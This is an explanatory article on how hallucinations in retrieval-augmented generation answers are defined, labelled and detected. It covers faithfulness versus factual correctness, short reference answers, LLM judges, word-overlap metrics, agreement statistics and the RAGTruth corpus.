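# Detecting hallucinations in retrieval-augmented answers when there is no single correct answer

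## Retrieval-augmented generation, hallucination and questions without a single correct answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search component has just fetched from a document collection, or knowledge base. The collection may be a company's internal files, a set of court judgments or the open web. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge it did not acquire in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

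RAG systems still make mistakes, which developers and users commonly call hallucinations. These are fairly easy to find when a question has one short answer, because an evaluator can write a reference answer beforehand and check the system's output against it. Many questions people ask RAG systems have no such answer, such as whether a trial of a four-day week went well or whether fasting is a good idea for someone with diabetes. The evaluator then needs another standard, and the choice of standard largely determines which sentences count as hallucinations.

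### How a RAG system produces an answer

Before anyone asks a question, developers split the documents into short chunks, because whole documents are too long to search well. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way and returns the chunks with the nearest vectors. Many systems also search for exact words, which works better for names and identifiers. A second model, the reranker, may then re-sort the results and pass on only the best few. The system adds these passages to the prompt with the question, and the language model (the generator) writes an answer, often with citations.

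Each of these steps can introduce an error that surfaces only in the final answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of this kind and collected its failures. For a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the retriever missed the chunk with the answer because it referred only to "the country". The split had separated it from the sentence with the name. For a question about the financing of two companies, every top-ranked chunk was about the same company. A third question required comparing two prison terms. The retriever found the passage with the longer term, eight years, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the generator, which then named the defendant with four years. The generator can also introduce errors of its own. In a summary of a patient's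 medical history, it included Parkinson's disease, which the retrieved records did not list as part of that history.

A RAG pipeline answered 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and a language model marked 832 of the answers as wrong. An automatic classifier attributed 239 of these errors to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. These counts are rough. Leung and colleagues checked 406 of the errors by hand and confirmed 377, and on those the classifier chose the same stage as the human labellers only 57.8% of the time. The humans attributed 161 errors to retrieval, compared with the classifier's 127. The classifier was even less accurate, at 40.3%, when it assigned more specific error types. It attributed only 34 of the 832 errors to fabrication, compared with 229 to chunks that the retriever missed and 178 to passages that the generator misread.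 Despite the classifier's mistakes, a gap this wide suggests that many wrong RAG answers are not fabricated.

A cited passage may not back the sentence that cites it, in which case evaluators say the sentence lacks support. Even when the passage does back the sentence, the model may not have used it. As Tang and colleagues point out, a model may already have the answer from training, as parametric knowledge, and merely attach a source to it. Testing whether the passage affected the answer requires removing it, or replacing it with a contradictory one, and seeing whether the answer changes.

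### Faithful answers and true answers

Evaluators usually check each claim in an answer separately, where a claim is a single statement. A claim is faithful, or grounded, if it is supported by the text the answer is supposed to be based on. It is factually correct if it is true, whether or not that text supports it.

A claim can be faithful to the retrieved text but false, or true but not supported by that text alone. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a web search for the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. One page gave 30 May 2017, which was the date of the last episode; the season had premiered on 4 April. An answer that copied the page's date would be faithful to the page but false. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a true claim that needs outside knowledge.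 A news article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986, and a model's summary correctly credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A reader can infer this from the article only by already knowing that the Masters champion receives a green jacket.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) argues that an evaluator should object to a true statement if the documents do not support it. The three work for a company that sells a RAG product, and they describe the implicit promise of such products as answering from the customer's documents or admitting that this is impossible. They call any answer without support in the knowledge base a "grounding violation", even if it is true. They reason that a model which falls back on parametric knowledge will be right when it happens to know the answer and will confidently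 fabricate one when it does not, and that a test of truth alone cannot detect this habit until it produces a false answer. This seems a good argument for an assistant that handles a firm's private records, where parametric knowledge is of little use. It is weaker for a general search assistant, whose users may welcome correct background information. Strict faithfulness to the documents also gives no protection when a document is itself wrong.

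The literature uses "hallucination" for failures of either test. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", while Do Rosario and colleagues reserve "factual hallucination" for wrong answers. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, takes the number of overlapping classifications as a sign that researchers are still settling their categories. It is safest to read "hallucination" as a claim that fails the test in use. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used and against which text. For example, an evaluator who tests faithfulness to a short reference answer will flag true details that the reference omits, a problem that *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection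 Benchmarks* (2026) examines.

Whole answers are harder to label than individual claims because they mix good and bad material. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions about company data, points out that a response can contain the expected answer and also unsupported claims. A response can also be faithful but incorrect, for instance when it says that evidence is missing although the question was answerable.

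### Contradicted claims and claims the passages do not mention

A claim can be unfaithful because the passages contradict it or because they do not address it. This distinction depends on entailment. One text entails another if a person who accepts the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. Natural language inference (NLI) models take two texts and predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled neutral.

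Ding and colleagues define this formally. D is the source document, E is knowledge about the outside world and s is a sentence in the answer. The document supports s if D entails s, and contradicts it if D entails not-s. If neither holds, they call s "out-dependent" if D and E together entail it, as with Nicklaus and the Masters, and fabricated if D and E together do not entail it.

Two of their examples show how small the errors can be. A report on a title fight said that José Aldo would be making an eighth defence of the belt against Conor McGregor, but a summary attributed the eighth defence to McGregor, which contradicts the report. A golf report said that five holes-in-one on a single day had equalled a record. A summary said that Camilo Villegas had equalled the record with two of them, which the annotators labelled as fabricated. An older pair of terms makes nearly the same distinction,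 with "intrinsic" hallucinations contradicting the source and "extrinsic" ones adding to it. Alansari and Luqman stress that extrinsic additions can be true.

Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several language models and found that information absent from the source document was a much more common problem than contradiction. The document supported 74% of the sentences. About 12% were fabricated, another 9% were out-dependent and roughly 3% contradicted the document. The hallucination rate is about 24% if out-dependent sentences count as hallucinations and about 15% if they do not. Each summary covered a single document, so these proportions may not apply to RAG answers that draw on many passages.

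Human labelling is slow, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted with a grading rule. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes such a prompt in full. The judge receives a source document and one sentence from a summary, and returns 1 if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in the sentence, and 0 otherwise. The prompt allows paraphrase and bare connectives such as "In summary". The judge must label doubtful cases "not faithful", so the sentence about Nicklaus would probably fail. Because the score can only be 0 or 1, it doesn't distinguish a contradiction from an omission. Verdicts can also change when the prompt is slightly reworded or the judge is run again, so careful evaluators first compare a sample of verdicts with human labels.

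### Why there may be no reference answer

Cattan and colleagues gathered 458 questions, retrieved about nine search results for each, and had expert annotators classify how the results related to one another. The annotators could write down one correct answer for 228 questions. They could not for the other 230, because the sources offered different but compatible answers or argued for opposing positions. The researchers deliberately drew on datasets known for conflicts, so the proportion in ordinary search traffic may differ. Their questions, together with those in a few other studies, illustrate most of the ways a reference answer can fail.

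The mildest problem is a question with several acceptable answers. In a police context, for example, "CI" can stand for confidential informant or circle inspector. An evaluator can handle this by listing the acceptable answers, which works as long as the list is complete. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, has reference answers of the form "any one of these" or "any K of these", where K is a set number.

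A list of acceptable answers doesn't help when experts disagree. Cattan and colleagues retrieved conflicting sources on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. One cites small human studies in which fasting reduced insulin requirements, and another advises people with diabetes against it. Lawyers face the same problem with questions that the courts have not settled. Cattan and colleagues want a system to present the competing positions neutrally. If the reference answer took one side, evidence for the other side would be counted as an error.

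Other answers depend on time or place. Web pages give the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage as 35, 37 or 38, partly because the pages date from different times. A reference answer from one year may be wrong the next. Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city.

A question can also be underspecified, so that nobody can tell which answer the user wants. "When did Toyota first come?" could be answered with 1933, 1937 or 1955, each the date of a different event in the company's history. This ambiguity affects graders as well as systems. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), human and model evaluators compared pairs of responses to vague queries, first with the query alone and then with follow-up questions and answers that spelled out what the user meant. The added context could reverse the ranking of two models. It also raised agreement between evaluators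 by 3 to 10 percentage points, so some of their disagreement evidently came from interpreting the queries differently.

Sometimes a question has one correct answer but the documents conflict over it, as the pages about *Prison Break* do. This causes trouble for any test of faithfulness. A detector that accepts any claim that at least one passage supports will accept the wrong date, and one that rejects any claim that some passage contradicts will also reject the right date. Outright misinformation of this sort was rare in the data, with 5 cases among the 458 questions, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

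Finally, the documents may not contain the answer. Leung and colleagues asked their system which stock exchange a company named Retail Emporium trades on. The answer was not in the documents, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange". It should have abstained, meaning declined to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines a faithful model as one that answers when the passages contain the key information and abstains when that information is removed. On this view, the same sentence can be a good answer with one set of passages and a bad one with another, even though the facts are the same.

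### An invented example: the four-day week

The following example is invented. A firm has tried a four-day week, and a manager asks the firm's RAG assistant whether the trial went well. The retriever returns two passages. According to passage 1, sales per employee rose 3% during the trial. According to passage 2, waiting times for customer support rose from 4 to 6 minutes. The assistant's answer has four sentences.

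| | Sentence in the answer | Relation to the passages | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sales per employee rose 3%. | Passage 1 supports it | Yes, if the firm's figures are right |
| B | Support waiting times fell. | Passage 2 contradicts it | No, if the firm's figures are right |
| C | Iceland ran public trials of shorter working hours. | Neither passage mentions it | Yes |
| D | On balance, the trial succeeded. | The passages neither state nor exclude it | Depends on how one weighs sales against waiting times |

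A strict test of faithfulness flags B, C and D, so three quarters of the answer counts as hallucinated. A test of factual correctness flags B, passes A and C, and gives no obvious result for D. An NLI model would probably label both C and D neutral, although they have little in common. Anyone can confirm C in an encyclopaedia, but no further document will settle D until somebody decides how many minutes of waiting a 3% rise in sales is worth.

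A reference answer would not help the evaluator here. One manager might write "Yes, productivity improved" and another "No, service got worse", and each could defend their answer from the same two passages. The grade for D would mostly depend on which of these the evaluator used as the reference. Without a reference answer, the evaluator can still establish that B is wrong and that the answer being graded leaves out the rise in waiting times, which is the main reason to doubt D.

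### Measuring detectors and agreement between labellers

A detector is any automatic method that flags an answer, a sentence or a shorter span as hallucinated. Evaluators compare its flags with human labels, mostly using precision and recall. Suppose human labellers consider 20 of 100 sentences hallucinated, and a detector flags 25 sentences, including 15 of those 20. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Its recall is the share of hallucinations it finds, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The 10 acceptable sentences it flagged are false positives.

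F1 combines the two figures into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The formula pulls the result towards the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. A poor detector can more easily score well on plain accuracy. The detector above labels 85 of the 100 sentences correctly, but one that never flagged anything would still label 80 correctly and find no hallucinations.

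Detectors differ widely in how they trade precision against recall. When Ding and colleagues tested language models as judges in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 had 90.1% precision and 21.3% recall, so about nine in ten of its flags were correct, but it missed almost four in five hallucinations. ReDeEP, a method that reads signals inside a model, found 66.7% of the hallucinations, but only about one in five of its flags was correct. GPT-5 was more balanced, with 69.8% precision and 71.0% recall. These scores exclude the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, which people are most likely to disagree about, so they probably overstate how well the detectors perform.

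All such scores take the human labels as given. To check the labels themselves, researchers have two people label the same material and compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each mark half of the sentences as hallucinated, they will agree on about 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

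The same raw agreement can give a much lower kappa when hallucinations are rare. If each labeller flags only 10% of the sentences, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of just 0.17. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right. Two labellers who apply the same test will agree on the sentence about Iceland, whether they test for faithfulness and flag it or test for truth and let it pass.

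## Marking 900 answers against short reference answers

Testing a hallucination detector requires answers already labelled as hallucinated or acceptable. To avoid labelling by hand, researchers often have a language model answer quiz-like questions and use a program to compare each answer with a short reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, by Jorma Valjakka and three colleagues at the University of Helsinki, examines the resulting labels. Although nearly all the questions have a settled answer and should be easy to mark, the labels are often wrong because a short reference leaves out most of what a good answer may contain.

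### Two rules for the same label

Valjakka and colleagues write a for an answer, R for the reference answers to the question and c for a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. They define two rules, each of which returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c

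fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or which is verifiable and false

The faithfulness rule flags an answer if any claim lacks support in the reference. The correctness rule flags it only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail, such as a date, name or number, is false.

One question in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. That is true, but the word "Melbourne" doesn't entail anything about Victoria. The answer therefore counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but passes under the correctness rule.

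The two rules give the same result on simpler answers. If the question is the capital of France, both pass "Paris" and flag "Lyon". Both also flag "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false and missing from the reference. The correctness rule flags an answer with a false detail even if the rest is right. "I am not sure" passes the correctness rule because it asserts nothing false, though it may be useless to the person asking.

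### The answers and their human labels

The 300 questions came in roughly equal parts from three public datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 answers.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the correctness rule, starting from the reference and turning to Wikipedia or a web search when the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 271, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, but agreed less on TruthfulQA, where kappa was 0.690. All the results below use the first annotator's labels, which mark 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as acceptable. The annotators did not log how often they needed outside sources, so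 the study cannot measure how often the short references were insufficient.

### One judge, two prompts

Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. Each received the question, the reference, the answer and a prompt stating one of the rules. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and forbids using outside knowledge. The correctness prompt states that a claim missing from the reference does not contradict it, and that correct extra details are acceptable.

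The difference was largest on Mistral-7B's answers, of which the annotator had flagged 153 and passed 147.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false positives / missed hallucinations | Kappa | Correctness prompt: false positives / missed hallucinations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 0 | 0.02 | 40 / 17 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 / 2 | 0.19 | 32 / 24 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 72 / 19 | 0.39 | 23 / 37 | 0.60 |
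| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 / 18 | 0.69 | 24 / 20 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 / 33 | 0.38 | 15 / 61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 / 28 | 0.21 | 34 / 52 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 / 43 | 0.28 | 2 / 117 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.4 missed no hallucinations under the faithfulness prompt, but only because it flagged 297 of the 300 answers. Its false positives fell from 144 to 40 with the correctness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, and its kappa on the other two models' answers rose only from 0.71 and 0.74 to 0.76.

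These results don't show that GPT-5.4 is the worse judge. Both models were prompted to flag anything the reference did not support, and nearly every full-sentence answer contains something that a two-word reference does not support. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have read the instruction more loosely, in a way that happened to match what the human annotator was doing. An evaluator who wanted strict faithfulness might prefer GPT-5.4. The data don't show which model applied the faithfulness rule better, because nobody labelled the answers by that rule. Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate why the two models differed.

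The correctness prompt was also longer and laid out as a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers again with two more prompts: a short statement of the correctness rule and a structured version of the faithfulness rule. Agreement with the human labels reached kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 for the short and long correctness prompts, but only 0.41 for the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 for the structured one. The rule therefore mattered far more than the layout, and spelling out the faithfulness rule in more detail reduced agreement.

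With the correctness prompt, the judge has to decide whether details are true without a source to look them up in, so the verdict depends on its parametric knowledge. For example, a judge may accept a false date for the founding of Paris if it lacks the correct one. Llama-3-8B did worst here, missing 117 of the 153 hallucinations, although all seven judges had passed a check on six simple constructed cases.

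### Cutting out the added details

If true additions cause the false positives, deleting them should make the flags disappear. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reduce each to its core by deleting words only. People then checked that each core still gave the same answer to the question, and rejected two. The remaining 138 shrank from an average of 48 words to 16.

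GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, wrongly flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, including the one about the River Yarra, and four went from passed to flagged. This is good evidence that added details cause many of the false positives, but it doesn't explain the 32 shortened answers that were flagged. Some of the shortened answers may still have contained extra material, since the human checkers were told not to look for it.

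### Word overlap, similarity and entailment

Before LLM judges became common, most programs compared an answer with its reference by counting shared words. ROUGE-L, the usual score, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer to get precision and by the length of the reference to get recall, and combines the two as F1. An answer that scores below a chosen threshold counts as hallucinated.

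The Yarra answer has 19 words, one of which is "Melbourne". Its precision is 1/19 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.10. Published detector studies have mostly used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5, so they would have labelled this answer a hallucination. A wrong answer can easily score higher. The reference for another question is "Security Management is the monthly magazine of ASIS International". An answer that replaced "Management" with "Technology" would be wrong but score 0.89.

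To improve ROUGE-L's results, Valjakka and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched human labels on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The chosen thresholds were about 0.03 to 0.07, so low that an answer could pass with very little overlap with the reference. ROUGE-L then flagged only 63 acceptable answers, but it missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations. BERTScore, which compares word embeddings and can therefore match synonyms, flagged 146 acceptable answers and missed 123 hallucinations. Neither metric reached a kappa of 0.5 on any model's answers.

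The strict entailment test, which applies the faithfulness rule almost literally, failed in the opposite direction. An NLI model took the reference as the first text and the answer as the second, and the program flagged every answer with a predicted entailment probability below 0.5. The test missed only 6 hallucinations but flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers.

At the usual threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L flags too many answers as hallucinations. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people label 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to questions that users had typed into Google. ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge both caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's flags were right, compared with 73.6% of the judge's. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on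 a random sample. They also found that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether or not they were correct.

Inaccurate labels can make a weak detector look good. Janiak and colleagues scored several detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random acceptable answer, where 0.5 is chance. One detector used perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's wording is under the model that generated it. On Mistral-7B's answers to the Google questions, it scored 0.852 against ROUGE-L labels but 0.584 against the judge's labels. They report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the lower score. Relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, perplexity scored about the same on average with either set of labels.

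Length probably explains some of the inflation. Several detectors give higher scores to longer answers, and ROUGE-L marks longer answers as hallucinated, so the detectors agree with ROUGE-L for a reason that has little to do with whether the answers are true. Repeating the sentences in Mistral-7B's answers, without changing the content, raised the score from 0.852 to 0.964.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of metrics with human labels, mostly on conversations in which a model had to answer from supplied text. A GPT-4 judge did best on average, with a weighted F1 of 0.74, where guessing would give 0.50 to 0.56. A consistency score from a popular evaluation suite did no better than chance. On two of the datasets, that score and a variant of BERTScore flagged every answer as hallucinated, yet still scored respectably because most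 of the answers were.

### How closely LLM judges match people

Results like these have pushed researchers towards LLM judges. *CHORD* (October 2026), a detector paper, rejects ROUGE-L as too noisy and uses GPT-4o to label each answer as correct, hallucinated or abstaining. GPT-4o receives one or more acceptable answers and sometimes a list of known traps.

Such judges can come close to human labels when the questions have clear answers. In *CrossHallu* (2026), which studies detection across languages and domains, GPT-4o compared answers with references and agreed with people on 91.1% of them, for a kappa of 0.82. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched the human labels supplied with TruthfulQA 95.3% of the time. It passed only 4 answers that people considered wrong but rejected 83 that they considered right, typically because the answer was hedged or incompletely phrased.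 Hedging is often appropriate when the evidence is mixed, so a judge that rejects hedged answers could agree with people less often on contested questions.

Agreement drops on longer and messier material. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared an LLM judge with humans on records of AI agents carrying out industrial tasks, and found a kappa of 0.456. The judge wrongly flagged 36 correct records and missed 12 hallucinated ones. In another 32 cases, the judge and the humans both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location.

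The task in *PRISM* (2026) is to reconstruct the instructions a language model was given, and a hallucination is an instruction that was not in the original. The first judge prompt reached a kappa of 0.441 with human labels. After the researchers rewrote it to more explicitly penalise unsupported goals and added conditions, kappa rose to 0.705. A stricter prompt helped here, while Valjakka and colleagues needed a more lenient one, but in both cases the prompt improved when it described the rule the human labellers were using. The PRISM researchers apparently tested the new prompt on the same labels that had exposed the old one's faults, so the gain may be overstated.

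Human labels are open to dispute too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined two datasets of labelled summaries by sending the cases where language models disagreed with the original human labels to new adjudicators. The adjudicators chose "hallucination" in 83% of these cases for one dataset and 73% for the other. The models' measured accuracy rose when the new labels replaced the old ones.

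### Having a model write the missing references

Marking answers this way requires a reference answer, but usually nobody has written one for the questions people put to chatbots. In *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) tried to use a model to supply the missing answers. They selected 500 difficult queries, 100 in each of five categories, from about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The categories included requests for information the model could not have, hard reasoning problems, and confused questions such as why "10 + 9 is 19" is incorrect.

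For each query, the researchers retrieved five passages from a web search and gave them to GPT-4, which wrote the reference answer, so the reference is itself the output of a RAG system. GPT-4 then judged other models' answers, passing those that were consistent with the reference or stated that the model could not help. By this measure, GPT-4-Turbo hallucinated on 18.6% of the queries and Alpaca 7B on 99.2%. Alpaca 7B is a weak early model that the researchers had used to select difficult queries.

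The method depends on the references being right. Three experts checked 20 of them and found hallucinations in one (5%), compared with four (20%) when GPT-4 answered without search. That sample is too small to support firm conclusions about the other 480. Zhu and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of experts, again on 20 queries. The verdicts matched on 17 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and 14 (70%) of GPT-4-Turbo's. Because most of the answers were acceptable, much of this agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa for GPT-4-Turbo's answers is only about 0.08. This small check therefore gives almost no evidence that GPT-4 could recognise a hallucination in GPT-4-Turbo's answers.

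The method also relies on one good answer to represent all the others. That is reasonable for a programming problem with a definite solution, but when a query calls for advice or an opinion, the judge may reject every defensible answer except GPT-4's own. The judging prompt adds to the risk because it requires GPT-4 to count anything that cannot be substantiated as a hallucination, which brings back a form of the faithfulness rule.

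Judges differ in how closely they follow a wrong reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to mark against whatever reference they were given. When the false references were random answers of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

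Neither behavior is safe when a model wrote the references. A judge that always follows the reference will repeat every mistake in it. A judge that relies on its training may correct some mistakes, but it may also overrule a correct reference based on newer search results. The judges in the experiment had almost no trouble when the replacement reference matched what they had learned in training. In HaluEval-Wild, GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers, so it was unlikely to catch its own errors.

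### What carries over to RAG answers

Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to questions that a model answers from memory, where the evaluator wants to know whether the answer is true. They note that in RAG, evaluators often want to measure faithfulness, in which case flagging a true addition is not an error.

The error rates should not carry over either. Retrieved passages contain far more than a one-word reference, and a page about the River Yarra might well mention that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Labelling against the passages, as in the RAGTruth dataset, removes many of the false positives caused by short references. The answering models were also small, and all the questions were in English.

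The sensitivity to the prompt probably carries over to RAG evaluation, since the evaluator also has to tell a judge how to treat claims that the retrieved text neither supports nor contradicts. The human labels used to check the judge must therefore follow the rule the evaluator intends.

Length is also a concern because RAG answers are often longer than replies to trivia questions. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Long answers contain more claims to check, so it is easier to overlook one. People may also find them harder to mark. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.75 on answers cut off at the length limit and 0.83 on complete ones.

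The correctness rule doesn't solve the problem of open-ended questions. In the four-day-week example, the grade for "On balance, the trial succeeded" would still depend on which manager wrote the reference. Without a reference, the sentence would pass, because a verdict on the trial is not a specific detail that anyone can look up. An answer that mentioned only the rise in sales would pass too, because the rule doesn't penalize omissions.

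## RAGTruth: labelling answers against the retrieved passages

Evaluators commonly check an answer against the retrieved passages, so nobody has to write a correct answer in advance. A person reads both and marks every stretch of text, or span, in the answer that the passages do not support. In this section, these unfaithful spans count as hallucinations even if they are true.

RAGTruth is a widely used collection of answers labelled against the retrieved passages. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it to capture hallucinations that models produce naturally, because most earlier collections contained errors that researchers had planted or provoked.

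### Building the corpus

Niu and colleagues gave six language models the same 2,965 inputs and collected one response from each model to each input, 17,790 in total. The models, all from 2023, were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

The inputs cover three tasks. In 989 cases, the models answered a question about daily life from three passages. They were prompted to rely strictly on the passages and to reply that they were unable to answer if the passages lacked the information. In 943 cases, they summarised a news article. In 1,033 cases, they wrote an overview of a restaurant or nightlife venue from up to three customer reviews and structured data, such as whether it had Wi-Fi or took reservations. Only the question-answering task closely resembles the RAG systems described so far.

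The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. Two of them labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. They agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination 91.8% of the time, but their agreement on the hallucinated spans was only 78.8%. Niu and colleagues do not report Cohen's kappa. If each annotator flagged about 43% of responses, the rate in the final labels, kappa for response-level agreement would be roughly 0.83.

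The final labels mark 14,289 hallucinated spans. Hallucinations appear in 29% of the answers to questions, 30% of the summaries and 69% of the business overviews. The models also differed widely. On the 989 questions, the annotators found hallucinations in 48 of GPT-4's answers and 510 of Llama-2-7B's.

### Conflicts and baseless information

Annotators labelled each hallucinated span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, which the source does not support. They also marked each hallucination as evident or subtle.

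One passage about ultrasounds gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the recommended time for 3D scans and 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. A model's answer included the advice to schedule the scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators labelled this an evident conflict. In an example of a subtle conflict, a summary of trademark law changed "disparaging" marks to "disqualified" ones.

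In one example of evident baseless information, a summary said that a divorced couple later reconciled, although the article mentioned no reconciliation. In a subtle example, a customer had praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the model's overview said it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The distinction seems hard to apply, since specific hours that appear in no source could easily count as evident.

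Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in their summaries.

### True statements missing from the passages

A model may add that a restaurant takes credit cards when the source doesn't mention payment. RAGTruth counts this as a hallucination even if the restaurant does take them. Niu and colleagues argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their parametric knowledge is out of date, and that RAG applications usually tell models not to add unsupported facts.

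RAGTruth also adds the tag "implicit_true" to spans that may be true, for users who might want a more lenient rule. The tag covers 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total. In answers to questions, it covers 846 of 2,927 spans, or 29%. A developer who is happy for an assistant to add correct background information would therefore reject up to 29% of the hallucination labels on that task, though the tag is weaker evidence of truth than a fact check.

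Another 1,642 spans come from empty fields in the business data. For example, annotators flagged an overview's claim that there was no Wi-Fi if the Wi-Fi field was blank, because a blank field means the answer is unknown.

### Detector scores on the original labels

Span labels allow evaluators to test whether a detector finds the error as well as whether it flags the right answers. They count characters. If S is the set of characters that the annotators marked and P is the set that the detector flagged, then:

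precision = |S ∩ P| / |P|

recall = |S ∩ P| / |S|

F1 combines the two as before. A detector can locate an error and still get a low F1. For example, the marked span in the ultrasound answer is 58 characters long. A detector that flagged only "20 and 32 weeks" would have perfect precision, but its recall would be 15/58, or 0.26, and its F1 would be 0.41.

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs, with 2,700 responses, for testing. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to list the hallucinated spans, caught 97.9% of the hallucinated responses, but only 46.9% of the responses it flagged had a hallucination label. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, did better after Niu and colleagues trained it on the rest of the corpus.

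*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest overall scores on the original labels. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to mark spans. When a training attempt scored below a threshold such as 0.6, a larger teacher model could criticise its reasoning and ask a guiding question without revealing the labelled spans, and the small model tried again. Extra attempts reduced its reward. Dong and colleagues set the threshold below a perfect match because some labels might be wrong. At test time the small model works alone and gets one attempt.

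| Detector | F1 on whole responses (%) | F1 on spans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted (2024) | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth (2024) | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| RAG-HAT (2024) | 83.9 | not reported |
| LettuceDetect-Large (2025) | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| o3, prompted | not reported | 51.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | not reported | 42.9 |
| SOPO (October 2026) | 84.8 | 63.3 |

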